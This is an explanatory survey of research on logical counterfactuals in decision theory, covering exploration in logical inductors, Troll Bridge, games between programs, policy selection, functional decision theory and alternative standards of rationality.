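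Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in a comment on the 2015 post whether this differs meaningfully from *proper equilibrium*, an older concept that also requires worse mistakes to be much rarer. Kosoy thought it plausible that the two are the same at zero temperature, and was unsure whether the difference at positive temperatures matters.

### A version of playing chicken?

A reader of the 2016 proposal, who said they couldn't follow the proofs closely, commented that it looked very similar to earlier attempts to repair decision theory, including one of their own. They thought these were all basically the same as "playing chicken with the universe", a rule that makes an agent immediately take any action it can prove it won't take. They saw that rule as the very-low-temperature case, and asked Kosoy to point out any real differences.

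Kosoy replied that the work was "more or less a formalisation" of the ideas in the reader's write-up. The main technical addition was to make the predictor random, so the proposal needs the matrix equation rather than ordinary conditional probabilities.

The chicken rule and the probability floor both stop the agent from becoming certain that it won't take some action. An agent with a sound theory never has to carry out the chicken rule, whereas an agent with a probability floor takes its worst action on some inputs. In return, the floor sets a definite lower limit on each action's probability, which limits the error in the action's estimated value.

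An agent that chooses single actions in this way would behave as causal decision theory recommends, so Kosoy's reply also mentioned a plan to have the agent choose a "logical policy" instead. In a game, this policy would specify how the agent responds to what the other players do.

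## Do agents that choose pseudorandomly decide well?

Pseudorandom choice makes good predictors agree about the value of each action. But they can agree on values that lead to bad choices, so researchers have tested these agents on decision problems where the best choice seems clear. The agents learn to take the ten-dollar bill, but they do badly when their payoff depends on what someone expects them to do.

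### An agent that surprises its own inductor

Garrabrant gives an agent for the five-and-ten problem that combines a logical inductor with exploration. Each day, the agent looks up the inductor's prices and follows the first of these rules that applies:

1. If "the agent takes 5" costs less than ε, take the 5.
2. If "the agent takes 10" costs less than ε, take the 10.
3. If the expected payoff conditional on taking the 5 is higher than the one conditional on taking the 10, take the 5.
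4. Otherwise, take the 10.

Here ε is a small number, such as 0.01. Rules 1 and 2 make the agent explore. They work like the sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below a threshold, which makes its price settle at that threshold. If the agent wrongly thinks the 10 is worth nothing, the price of "the agent takes 10" therefore stays close to 1 cent, and the agent takes the 10 on roughly 1% of days. No efficient trader can pick out those days in advance.

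This ruins the wealthy trader that kept the estimated value of the 10 near zero. About one in a hundred of its bets about the 10 now counts instead of being called off, and the trader loses money on each one that counts. Once it has lost enough, the estimate rises and the agent starts taking the 10. Garrabrant guarantees that the proportion of days on which the agent has taken the 5 keeps coming back to about ε or less.

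The agent still takes the worse action now and then, forever. The discussion of *What Would I Do?* mentions that an agent can explore less and less often, so that the proportion of exploratory days falls to zero. For example, if it explored with probability 1/n on day n, it would explore about 14 times in the first million days and never stop entirely. But Demski notes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that if one action were pressing a button that destroys the world, an agent forced to explore would eventually press it.

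### A predictor that cannot foresee the exploration

In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a small sum, here $100. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

*Agent Simulates Predictor* is a version in which the predictor has less computing time than the agent, so the agent can calculate the prediction before choosing. In the version for logical inductors in Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), the agent uses the prices for day n, while the predictor has time to calculate only the prices for some earlier day. It might fill the closed box if those prices give at least a 95% probability that the agent will take one box. The payoffs are:

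| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000,100 | $100 |

Suppose the agent faces this problem every day, starts by taking one box, and explores by taking both on 1% of days. The predictor can't tell which days these are, so it always gives a 99% probability to the agent taking one box and always fills that box. The agent receives $1,000,000 on ordinary days and $1,000,100 on exploratory days. It therefore estimates that taking both boxes is worth $100 more, and switches to taking both.

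After enough days, the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the closed box empty. The agent receives $100 on ordinary days and nothing on the rare days when it explores by taking one box. It estimates $100 for taking both boxes and $0 for taking one, so it never switches back. An agent that took one box every day would have received $1,000,000 each time.

At every stage, the agent accurately estimates what happens when it takes an action that the predictor didn't foresee. But to decide well, it needs to know what would happen if it took one box *predictably*. Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) points out that ordinary exploration gives the agent no information about that.

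Kosoy's selection rule has the same problem. If the predictor can't foresee the computed numbers that determine the agent's choice, the contents of the closed box don't vary with the action. The regression then assigns a value $100 higher to taking both boxes than to taking only the closed one. The stability theorem ensures only that other good estimators agree.

The predictor doesn't have to be weaker than the agent. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the predictor is the agent's own inductor. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent receives the value of the bill it takes plus $100 times the price of "the agent takes 5". If the agent almost always takes the 5, so that this price is 99 cents, it receives $104 on ordinary days and $109 when it explores by taking the 10. It therefore learns to take the 10. The price then falls to 1 cent, and the agent receives $11.

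An agent of this kind also ends up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. With the payoffs used earlier, it gets 2 points when both players cooperate, but 3 points when it explores by defecting, because the opponent doesn't foresee this. So it learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, which leaves each with 1 point.

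Garrabrant sees a general problem with learning from exploration. An action can have different consequences depending on whether the agent takes it because it looks best or because an exploration rule requires it. The two kinds of choice may take different amounts of time to compute, and others may find one easier to predict. But the agent gets its evidence about the actions it normally avoids from exploration, then uses that evidence to make deliberate choices.

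### Exploring predictably

The agent could instead explore on days that others can predict. But if its own inductor can predict them too, it can also predict which action the agent will take, and the conditional prices for the other actions are again poorly determined.

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (Nisan, 2018) tries to avoid this by using two stages of the same inductor. The early stage determines whether the agent explores and provides the estimates the agent uses to compare its actions. The early stage can't predict the exploration, but a predictor that has run for longer can. So in Agent Simulates Predictor, the closed box is empty whenever the agent explores by taking both boxes. The estimates become $1,000,000 for taking one box and $100 for taking both, and the agent takes one box.

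The drawback is that these estimates leave out everything the later stage has worked out. Nisan shows why this matters by adding a payment that sometimes makes it worthwhile to take both boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box with $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability it assigns to the agent taking one box. On a tenth of days, taking both boxes also earns a $2,000,000 bonus, but only the later stage can tell which days these are. The best policy is to take both boxes on bonus days and one box on other days, which earns about $1,100,000 a day on average.

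If the agent does this, the early stage learns that taking both boxes almost always comes with the bonus. It therefore values taking both boxes at about $2,900,000 and taking one at $900,000, even on days without a bonus. An agent that followed these estimates would take both boxes every day, so it can't be following the best plan.

Nisan wants to combine the early stage's uncertainty about the action with the later stage's information about the bonus. If that information were independent of the action, the early stage could condition on it, but here it reveals the action. The agent therefore gives the early stage a noisy version, which preserves as much information as possible while remaining independent of the action. This resembles *differential privacy*, a set of methods for publishing information from private data without exposing individual records. Nisan claimed that, for a broad class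 of problems, an agent with a suitable inductor and choice of noisy information does about as well in the long run as any agent that always takes the same action.

Nisan later added a note saying that the article "has major flaws". The proposal maximised the information that the noisy version gives someone who already knows the action, but the theorem and examples work only if one maximises the information it gives someone who doesn't. In the bonus example, the action already reveals almost everything about the bonus, so a noisy version with no information would come close to the original maximum. Nisan also conceded that the results depend heavily on which information one starts with, and that it isn't enough for this information to be "sufficiently rich".

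A few months later, in *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018), Nisan described a difficulty that remained because in the later stages it is already known whether the agent is about to explore. Some actions are therefore known not to occur, and conditioning on them is as hard as before. One reader replied that exploration is a "hack", because an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already uncertain about what it will do, and this uncertainty should be enough. Another pointed out that algorithms for choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts also rely on exploration. The first reader answered that exploring a slot machine provides information for later rounds, whereas exploring in a single decision only makes the estimates well defined.

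### Troll Bridge

Exploration can also fail when the agent reasons from proofs. In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, a problem based on results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent wants to cross a bridge. It gets 10 for crossing safely and 0 for staying. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

The earlier example of an action that is rewarded only if Peano arithmetic is consistent has the same structure. Demski finds it understandable that an agent that acts only on proofs would not cross, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. An agent that uses probabilities should be able to accept a small risk, so Demski looks at one that assigns probability 0 to everything its theory refutes and follows a version of the chicken rule. If it assigns probability 0 to either crossing or staying, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes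 the action with the higher conditional expected value, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because it assigned crossing probability 0.

Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it receives −10". The agent's theory can reason as follows:

1. Suppose B is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Since B is provable, the agent is certain of it. Unless crossing has probability 0, the expected value of crossing is −10, which is worse than staying. So the agent can only have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of 0.
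4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent receives −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent finds this proof, values crossing at −10 and stays. The proof makes it certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it would stay even if an explosion were worth only −0.000001. If it instead thought there was a 1% chance that its logic would fail and the bridge would blow up, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

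Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge on exploratory crossings. Demski considers this a fair extension, because exploration rules like Garrabrant's are a softer version of the chicken rule, with a threshold of ε instead of 0. The proof changes only slightly. If B is provable for today's crossing, the agent will cross only if it is exploring or following the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so B is true. Demski reports that the argument also works for an exploring agent with a logical inductor, but omits the proof. Such an agent may cross safely for a long time, receiving 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

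A reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without using proofs, has a milder problem. If the troll punishes exploration, the learner may never learn to cross if it starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing, but it will keep crossing if that estimate starts high enough. In Troll Bridge, the agent stops crossing whatever its initial beliefs. Kosoy and Appel's optimal estimators don't use proofs either, so the Troll Bridge argument doesn't apply to them directly.

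### Replies to Troll Bridge

One reader thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. Demski conceded that this may be reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, but not for one that can take risks.

Demski compares the probabilistic agent's reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that moving their queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players move their queen into danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so they decide against the move. This is a bad argument because the player would be moving the queen for a good reason. Demski agreed with another reader's suggestion that the agent's conditional prediction is right for an observer, who could infer from seeing the agent cross that its logic is broken, but wrong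 for the agent when it is deciding.

In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Paul Christiano said he didn't believe the argument applies to logical inductors, and suggested considering a trader who starts with 90% of the wealth and wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, a proof that crossing is bad would ruin this trader immediately.

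*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) traces the difficulty to how the standard algorithm limits traders' budgets. Once the deductive process has published a theorem, buying shares in it can't lose money in any plausible world, so a trader with a tiny budget can buy an enormous number of them. If a proof of B appeared, such traders would overwhelm the rich trader and the agent would stay, which is the link from proof to behaviour that step 3 requires.

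The proposed repair limits how many shares each trader can trade in a day, based on its budget and its past gains and losses. A rich trader can then keep the estimated value of crossing high even after a proof of B appears, so the agent would still cross. The proof therefore fails at step 3. The resulting prices no longer meet the logical induction criterion, because some traders with rapidly growing bets can exploit them. *Passing Troll Bridge* claims that the prices still have all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors.

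The repair depends on an unproved claim that a gambler who bets at bad odds against a much richer opponent will very probably never become as rich as that opponent. It also assumes that the deductive process doesn't tend to publish the results of explosions before those of safe crossings. The post calls its solution "horribly hacky".

*Passing Troll Bridge* also disputes Garrabrant's argument that some logical inductors lead an agent without exploration to settle on the five-dollar bill. If a proof appeared that taking the ten-dollar bill pays $10, small traders could overwhelm the wealthy trader who kept its estimated value low. The post conjectures that any logical inductor could lead the agent to either bill, depending on the order in which proofs appear.

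In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects that limiting how prices respond to proofs is unprincipled. If prices respond slowly to a theorem, traders can make easy money, so the usual standards for good beliefs favour a faster response, which makes the agent fail to cross again.

Demski suggests giving the agent separate counterfactual estimates that it doesn't compute from conditional probabilities. If B were provable, the conditional value of crossing would be −10, but the counterfactual value could still be 10. The agent would cross because crossing looked good, the troll would leave the bridge alone, and the agent would receive 10. So the provability of B would no longer imply B, and Löb's theorem would not apply. Without a proof of B, the conditional value can also be 10, and the two estimates agree in practice. This agreement matters because Demski argues that one can Dutch-book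 any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski had not yet constructed estimates that behave this way.

### Games between programs

The agent in the prisoner's dilemma defects because it evaluates each move as if its opponent couldn't foresee it. Kosoy proposed in 2015 that players should use the temperature rule to choose among rules for responding to each other, rather than among moves.

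A game is in *thermodynamic equilibrium* when every player's probabilities follow the temperature rule, with expected payoffs calculated from the other players' probabilities. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that every game has such an equilibrium at any positive temperature. A zero-temperature equilibrium is a limit of these equilibria as the temperature falls to zero, and every game has one too.

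Choosing pseudorandomly doesn't produce cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating, so each player cooperates with probability 0.119 at a temperature of 0.5 and never cooperates at zero temperature.

Players can do better if they choose programs that read each other's code. For example, a program might cooperate if its opponent's code begins with the same text as its own, and otherwise defect. Two such programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to a different program. But a program that cooperates with a probability of only 10% when the text matches is also in equilibrium with itself, because if one player switches, the other's program is certain to defect. Each player then gets 1.1 points on average, compared with 2 if both always cooperated. According to Kosoy, even the zero-temperature test doesn't rule out this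 equilibrium.

Kosoy interprets such programs as an endless tower of threats. Each program threatens to defect unless the other cooperates with exactly the required probability, then threatens to defect unless the other makes the same threat, and so on. If the tower had a top, no player would have a reason to make the highest threat, and each threat below it would fail in turn.

In the *metathreat hierarchy*, the tower has a top level. Level 0 is the original game. At level 1, each player chooses a rule that takes the opponent's move and the results of m coin tosses and returns a move. At level 2, the players choose rules for responding to level-1 rules, and so on. Kosoy requires each rule to have at least one response that remains possible whatever the opponent does. This ensures that the probabilities of the moves settle to a single set of values.

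For the prisoner's dilemma with a large number m of coin tosses, Kosoy believes that level 1 has only one equilibrium at zero temperature. In it, each player always cooperates if the opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability 2⁻ᵐ if the opponent defects. With ten coin tosses, this probability is 1/1024. If one player cooperates with probability c, the other cooperates with probability c + (1 − c)/1024. This can hold for both players only if c is 1, so both always cooperate.

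A player who ignored the opponent and cooperated 90% of the time would make the opponent cooperate about 90% of the time too, and get about 1.9 points instead of 2. But if a lone defector got 5 points instead of 3, two players who both cooperated 75% of the time would get about 2.13 points each, so both would prefer to cooperate less. Kosoy confirmed in a comment that these rules are not an equilibrium when mutual cooperation is worth less than the average of the payoffs for lone defection and lone cooperation.

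Standard theorems imply that the equilibria exist, but Kosoy only says "we believe" about the main result for the prisoner's dilemma and about the claim that mutual defection is unstable when programs read each other's code. Kosoy leaves open whether the equilibria stop changing at high levels and whether they are efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for everyone.

When Kosoy's two-stage agent chooses its rule by logical coin flips, the estimators that evaluate the rules can't predict the choice, but the opponent can by the time it has to respond. An agent needs the same combination to do well in Agent Simulates Predictor.

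### Choosing policies instead of actions

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* applies a similar idea to logical inductors. A *policy* here is a program that takes the inductor's prices for day n and returns an action. The agent first runs the inductor only up to a much earlier day f(n), such as the logarithm of n, and uses those prices to choose the policy with the highest conditional expected payoff. If n is a million and the logarithm has base 2, these are the prices for day 20. The agent explores by occasionally choosing a policy pseudorandomly, in a way the early prices can't predict. Either way, it then runs the inductor up to day n and takes the action the policy returns.

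In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent does well if the predictor has enough time to calculate which policy the agent chose. The predictor then responds to that policy even when the agent is exploring, so the agent learns that one-boxing policies pay about $1,000,000. If the predictor fills the closed box whenever the agent's probability of taking one box is at least 95%, the agent can do slightly better by taking one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, for an average of about $1,000,005.

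Policies also help an agent that knows something the predictor doesn't. Garrabrant describes a problem with a random bit that only the agent knows. As before, the agent receives the value of the bill it takes. If the bit is 1, it also receives $100 multiplied by the probability, according to a very powerful predictor, that it would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. An agent that chooses after learning the bit always takes the 10, because the prediction doesn't affect its payoff if the bit is 0, and if the bit is 1, it can no longer change what it would have done if the bit had been 0. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets only $10. If it followed the policy of taking the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1, it would get $5 or $110, an average of $57.50.

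An agent can choose this policy if it decides before it learns the bit. When the hidden fact is the result of a calculation, the agent has to decide before doing the calculation. Demski finds that policy selection solves a closely related problem, as long as the early prices don't yet predict the result.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Demski suggests NicerBot, a policy that cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the opponent's probability of cooperating. This resembles Kosoy's rule and encourages the opponent to cooperate. Demski considers it a plausible outcome, but not an equilibrium, because a player facing NicerBot would gain by cooperating slightly less. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski adds that a shrewd opponent could refuse to cooperate until the agent adopted a policy that was much easier to exploit.

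The main weakness of policy selection is that nothing determines the best choice of f. If f grows quickly, the early prices may already include information that the agent should have ignored when choosing its policy. If f grows slowly, policy selection solves more problems, but the agent takes much longer to find good policies, and the logical induction criterion doesn't ensure that prices on a day as early as day 20 are sensible. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" that gives no insight into the underlying problem. Demski is fairly sure that it doesn't solve Troll Bridge, because however slowly f grows, the early prices will eventually reflect the proof that crossing is bad.

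In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski describes "a race to make the most uninformed decision", a further problem that arises when several agents choose policies this way. Each agent wants to commit to a policy before the others, so that the others have to respond to it. To do this, it has to base its choice on the prices of an ever earlier day, even though comparing policies is harder than comparing actions.

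## Can the problem be solved or avoided without pseudorandom choice?

An agent that chooses pseudorandomly sometimes takes an action it considers worse, and it can do badly when its payoff depends on a prediction. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to deal with the actions an agent doesn't take. Some define logical counterfactuals directly, some argue that agents don't need them, and others change the standard a rational agent must meet. A common test for these approaches is what each implies about the $10 in the five-and-ten problem if the agent takes the $5.

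### The closest world in which the agent takes the 10

Defining counterfactuals directly would help an agent pass Troll Bridge. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an agent can easily do so with any notion of counterfactuals, physical or logical, that is separate from its conditional probabilities.

On the standard account in philosophy, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is trivially true whatever B is. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates the problem with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's attempt to square the circle, which is impossible. If he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, but sick children in Afghanistan would not have been cured. On the standard account, it is also true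 that the children would have been cured.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends this result because it keeps the logic of conditionals strong. But it is useless to an agent deciding between two bills, because it makes "if I took the 10, I would get $10" and "if I took the 10, I would get nothing" both true.

Daniel Nolan's alternative adds impossible worlds and treats every possible world as more similar to ours than any impossible one. Conditionals about possible events therefore work as before. But an impossible world can contain any set of sentences. It might contain "A and B" without containing A, so we can't draw even simple conclusions about what happens there.

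Huang and Wen therefore separate two kinds of impossibility. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but we can suppose it had 50 and reason normally, for example to conclude that it would still be a metal. They assign such suppositions to worlds that obey classical logic, and outright contradictions to a separate group of worlds where logic can fail.

To apply this system to the $10, we have to decide whether arithmetic counts as part of logic. If it does, "the agent takes the 10" is true only in worlds where logic can fail, and nothing there connects taking the 10 with receiving $10. If we instead treat arithmetic as necessary but outside logic, like the atomic number of gold, classical logic still applies. The agent then receives $10, provided that the universe's payment rule stays the same in the worlds we consider. The system doesn't guarantee this. Huang and Wen deliberately allow necessary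 truths to fail under an impossible supposition, so that we can suppose, say, that water isn't H₂O. We can use the system to reason about worlds we have already chosen, but we still need a way to choose them.

### Rankings and graphs

Soares and Fallenstein tried to trace effects through a graph. For logical counterfactuals, that method is equivalent to ranking worlds by similarity, in the following sense.

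Let C(φ) be the set of all sentences that would be true if φ were true. The first method ranks all sets of sentences, consistent or not, and lets C(φ) be the highest-ranked set that contains φ. The second assigns each sentence to a point in a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Supposing φ can then change only φ and the sentences reachable from it along the arrows. Any function C that fits one description also fits the other, given a suitable ranking or graph.

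The reason is that both methods rule out cycles. Suppose that ψ would be true if φ were, and φ would be true if ψ were. Then C(φ) and C(ψ) each contain both sentences. In the ranking, C(φ) is the highest-ranked set containing φ, so it ranks at least as high as C(ψ). By the same argument, C(ψ) ranks at least as high as C(φ), so they must be the same set. In the graph, arrows would lead from φ to ψ and back. Since the graph has no loops, both sentences must be at the same point, and the method requires such sentences to have the same consequences. Conversely, if C has no cycles of any length, we can construct a ranking by placing C(φ) above every other set that contains φ.

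A single pair of false sentences would therefore refute both methods if each clearly would follow from the other but the two led to different worlds. The equivalence doesn't show whether such a pair exists, and it doesn't help us choose a ranking or graph. We can rank a world in which the 10 pays $10 either above or below one in which it pays nothing without creating a cycle.

We might get the graph from proofs, by giving each sentence a node and drawing a line for each step of inference. But facts of arithmetic are so closely connected that it is hard to change only one. If 2 + 2 were 5, then 2 + 3 would be 6, and almost every other sum would change too. We would also have to remove a whole set of sentences, large enough to block every proof of the fact we want to change, because if we denied only one sentence, we could still prove its double negation and recover the sentence from that.

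In the five-and-ten problem, we would block every proof that the agent takes the 5, suppose that it takes the 10, and keep the universe's code. The remaining proofs would show that it receives $10. But we can block the same proofs by removing different sets of sentences. Removing a fact about the agent's last comparison leaves the universe's payments the same, while removing a basic fact of arithmetic that the universe's program also uses may change them. This method has no general rule for choosing which set to remove.

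### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2018, an agent should choose the best output for its decision algorithm. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent takes one box because a good predictor would have foreseen that output and filled the closed box. To compare outputs, the agent has to work out what would happen if its algorithm returned something it doesn't return.

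*operationalizing fdt* tries to define this supposition using the Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and takes them to town only if the driver predicts that they will pay on arrival. The traveller is now in town and has to decide whether to pay. In a graph of logical causes, being in town depends on whether the traveller's algorithm pays.

The traveller knows that they are in town, so refusing to pay still looks better even after they cut the arrows into the algorithm's output. They also have to forget everything that depends on the output, including where they are. They can then work out that an algorithm that refuses to pay would have left them in the desert. Ordinary causes don't require this step, because the effects of a present action lie in the future and the agent hasn't observed them yet.

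*Operationalizing FDT* suggests finding the arrows by checking which logical facts become independent of each other once we know a third. But this requires probabilities for facts that the agent may already know. The agent could get them from the prices a logical inductor set before those facts were settled. Another suggestion is to measure how much an argument for one fact helps construct an argument for another, which would work even for facts the agent knows.

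To estimate the value of taking the $10, the agent could go back to a day when the inductor was unsure which bill the agent would take. If the inductor had already learned the payoffs, the estimate would be $10. But if the inductor already considered taking the $10 very unlikely, its conditional estimate could be as wrong as in Garrabrant's example. Going further back would discard more knowledge about the payoffs, which is the same difficulty as choosing the early day in policy selection.

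Several graphs can also fit the same probabilities, as with the guessed coin. *operationalizing fdt* replies that real graphs contain so many variables that some pattern of dependence will probably show whether one fact causes another. But it concedes that a step in its procedure still relies on intuition.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that FDT usually doesn't need counterpossibles. The phrase "the agent's algorithm" can refer to a particular mathematical function or to whichever function the agent happens to use. In the second sense, the algorithm could have returned something else, because the agent could have used a different function. Similarly, if the winning number in a lottery is 7, the winning number could have been even because another number could have won, though 7 could not have been even. Kocurek thinks the second sense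 is enough for FDT's main recommendations, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

This reply doesn't work for an agent that is certain which function it uses and would still use that function whatever the function returned. Few people are in this position, but Kocurek accepts that a program with access to its own source code might be. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has this access, so it may still need a counterpossible.

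The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz worries that probabilities under an impossible supposition would break the axioms of probability. If we suppose "A and not-A", both A and not-A should have probability 1, but the axioms require their probabilities to sum to 1. Kocurek answers that the agent can use "not" non-classically within the supposition, while the theorist who describes the agent's probabilities uses it classically. With a separate symbol for each meaning, the theorist's probabilities still obey the axioms.

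The agent also has to know which counterpossibles are true. Kocurek suggests that supposing something impossible means temporarily reinterpreting the words. On this view, the agent looks for interpretations that make "my program returns 10" true and checks what else is true under them. It could let "my program" refer to a program that takes the 10, and then it would receive $10. But it could also let the numeral "10" stand for the number 5. The sentence is then already true, and the agent still has only a five-dollar bill. Kocurek acknowledges that the theory is incomplete, because there is a vast range of possible interpretations and people consider only a few reasonable ones.

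### No fact about the 10

One way to avoid logical counterfactuals is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent takes one action and receives one payoff. While deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can assume "I take the 10" and reason from there without contradicting anything it knows. In the same way, we can reason from the assumption that 7614829 is prime until we discover that 271 divides it.

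On this view, the agent can conclude before it acts that taking the 10 pays $10, and choose on that basis. After it has taken the 5 and worked out that its code had to return 5, there is no right answer to what it would have received for taking the 10.

This approach avoids having to describe an impossible world. But the agent still needs good conditional beliefs while it is deciding, which is where the original problem arose. A spurious proof can convince it too early that the 10 pays nothing. To prevent this, the agent needs something like the chicken rule, but then it fails at Troll Bridge. The approach also makes it hard to judge whether another agent chose well. Someone who has already run that agent's program can prove that it takes the 5, so for them every conditional about its taking the 10 is trivially true.

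*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* distinguishes between the positions of an observer and an agent. An observer can ask which decision earns the most, but an agent that knows it maximises utility should ask this only about possibilities in which it is a maximiser. In the five-and-ten problem, the observer can compare a program that takes the 5 with a different program that takes the 10, and see that the second earns more. This involves no contradiction, because neither program is assumed to return anything other than its actual output. But an agent that knows it is a maximiser may find that only one of the two actions is consistent with that fact, which leaves it no alternative to compare.

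*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes progress from the observer's position. It ranks decision theories by the expected utility of the agents who follow them. Under certain assumptions, causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory, and a third theory, PDT, does at least as well as any other. One assumption is that following a theory affects an agent's utility only through the act it leads to. Another is that each agent has correct models of whatever it needs to know to choose its act. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would need a correct model of the value of taking the 10, so the result assumes an answer to our question.

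FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, avoids the comparison because it does not evaluate what would happen if it defected. *Math for AI safety* reports that researchers have formalised this kind of reasoning in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with an automated system that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. In the five-and-ten problem, the equivalent would be a program hard-coded to take the 10, which needs no counterfactuals, but only because its programmer has already made the decision.

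### Different source code

Another way to avoid impossible worlds is to let the source code change. Suppose a robot learns that its code is A and takes the 5. If it had taken the 10 instead, its code would have been some other program B, because A returns 5. A world in which the robot has code B is not contradictory. The robot can therefore value the 10 at $10, the amount a robot with code B receives, even if it has a proof that A takes the 5.

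But many programs take the 10, so we need to decide which one is B. We may also have to change the past, because the programmers would have had some reason to write B instead of A. The most plausible world in which they wrote B may differ from ours in ways that affect the payoff.

For example, suppose an agent has played the five-and-ten problem a hundred times, knows that the 10 is better, and considers taking the 5. A program that takes the 5 after all that experience is unusual, so the worlds in which someone would write it might be unusual too. In some of them, the five-dollar bill might come with a $100 prize. The agent could then take the 5 because it associates that choice with the prize, although the real world has no prize.

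One reply is that it would be even stranger for a perfect maximiser to take the worse bill, so it makes more sense to imagine a program that isn't a maximiser. Another is to let B be an exact copy of A, except that B returns 10 in this one situation. This keeps the rest of the world almost unchanged and values the 10 correctly. But a troll could punish programs that contain such exceptions, and the agent would then avoid an action that would be safe if taken for ordinary reasons. The person who proposed this idea has since said that it works less well than they first thought.

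### Planning for the worst case

An agent could also use a different standard for choosing. In 2020, Kosoy and a co-author introduced *infra-Bayesianism*, in which an agent reasons with a set of probability distributions instead of just one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies this approach to agents that learn from rewards.

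A worst-case rule values each action by its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. If every distribution gives the 10 an expected payoff of $10, the agent takes it. If even one distribution gives the 10 an expected payoff of $0, the agent values it at $0 and takes the 5, so it gets no evidence against that distribution. The value the agent assigns to the 10 therefore depends on which distributions it starts with and how it removes the wrong ones.

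### Testing promises instead of valuing untaken actions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rationality that doesn't refer to the payoffs of untaken actions. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option for each decision and promises a reward. The theory usually covers all hypotheses computable within some time limit.

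The agent has to meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not be higher than its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. To get this evidence, the agent tests the hypothesis by doing what it recommends. The record of a hypothesis is

Σ (rₜ − hₜ),

where the sum runs over the tests so far, rₜ is the reward the agent received at test t, and hₜ is the reward the hypothesis promised. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

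For the two bills, let $20 count as 1, so the 5 is worth 0.25 and the 10 is worth 0.5. Suppose the agent always takes the 5 and estimates 0.25. One hypothesis always recommends the 10 and promises 0.5. Because this is more than the agent's estimate, the agent has to test the hypothesis. It receives exactly 0.5 each time, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent has no evidence against it. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.5 on all but finitely many days. Its average reward must then also reach 0.5, so it has to take the 10 on almost every day. It learns to do this even though the theory gives the 10 no value on days when the agent takes the 5.

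Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small daily allowance, which for hypothesis i on day n could be 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so it can always save enough for another try, but the total allowance given to all hypotheses per day shrinks to zero.

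Suppose there are three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Recommends | Promises | Reward when followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | the 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | the 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The hypotheses all start with no money. Hypothesis 1 wins ties, and it wins on the first two days. By day 3, hypothesis 2 has saved 0.375, so it outbids hypothesis 1 and receives 0.5. It can then afford to bid 0.5 every day and wins almost all the time. Hypothesis 3 saves its allowance until day 52, when it has slightly more than 0.5 and wins. It receives only 0.25, so it loses about half its money. It wins again around day 490 and then around day 4,650.

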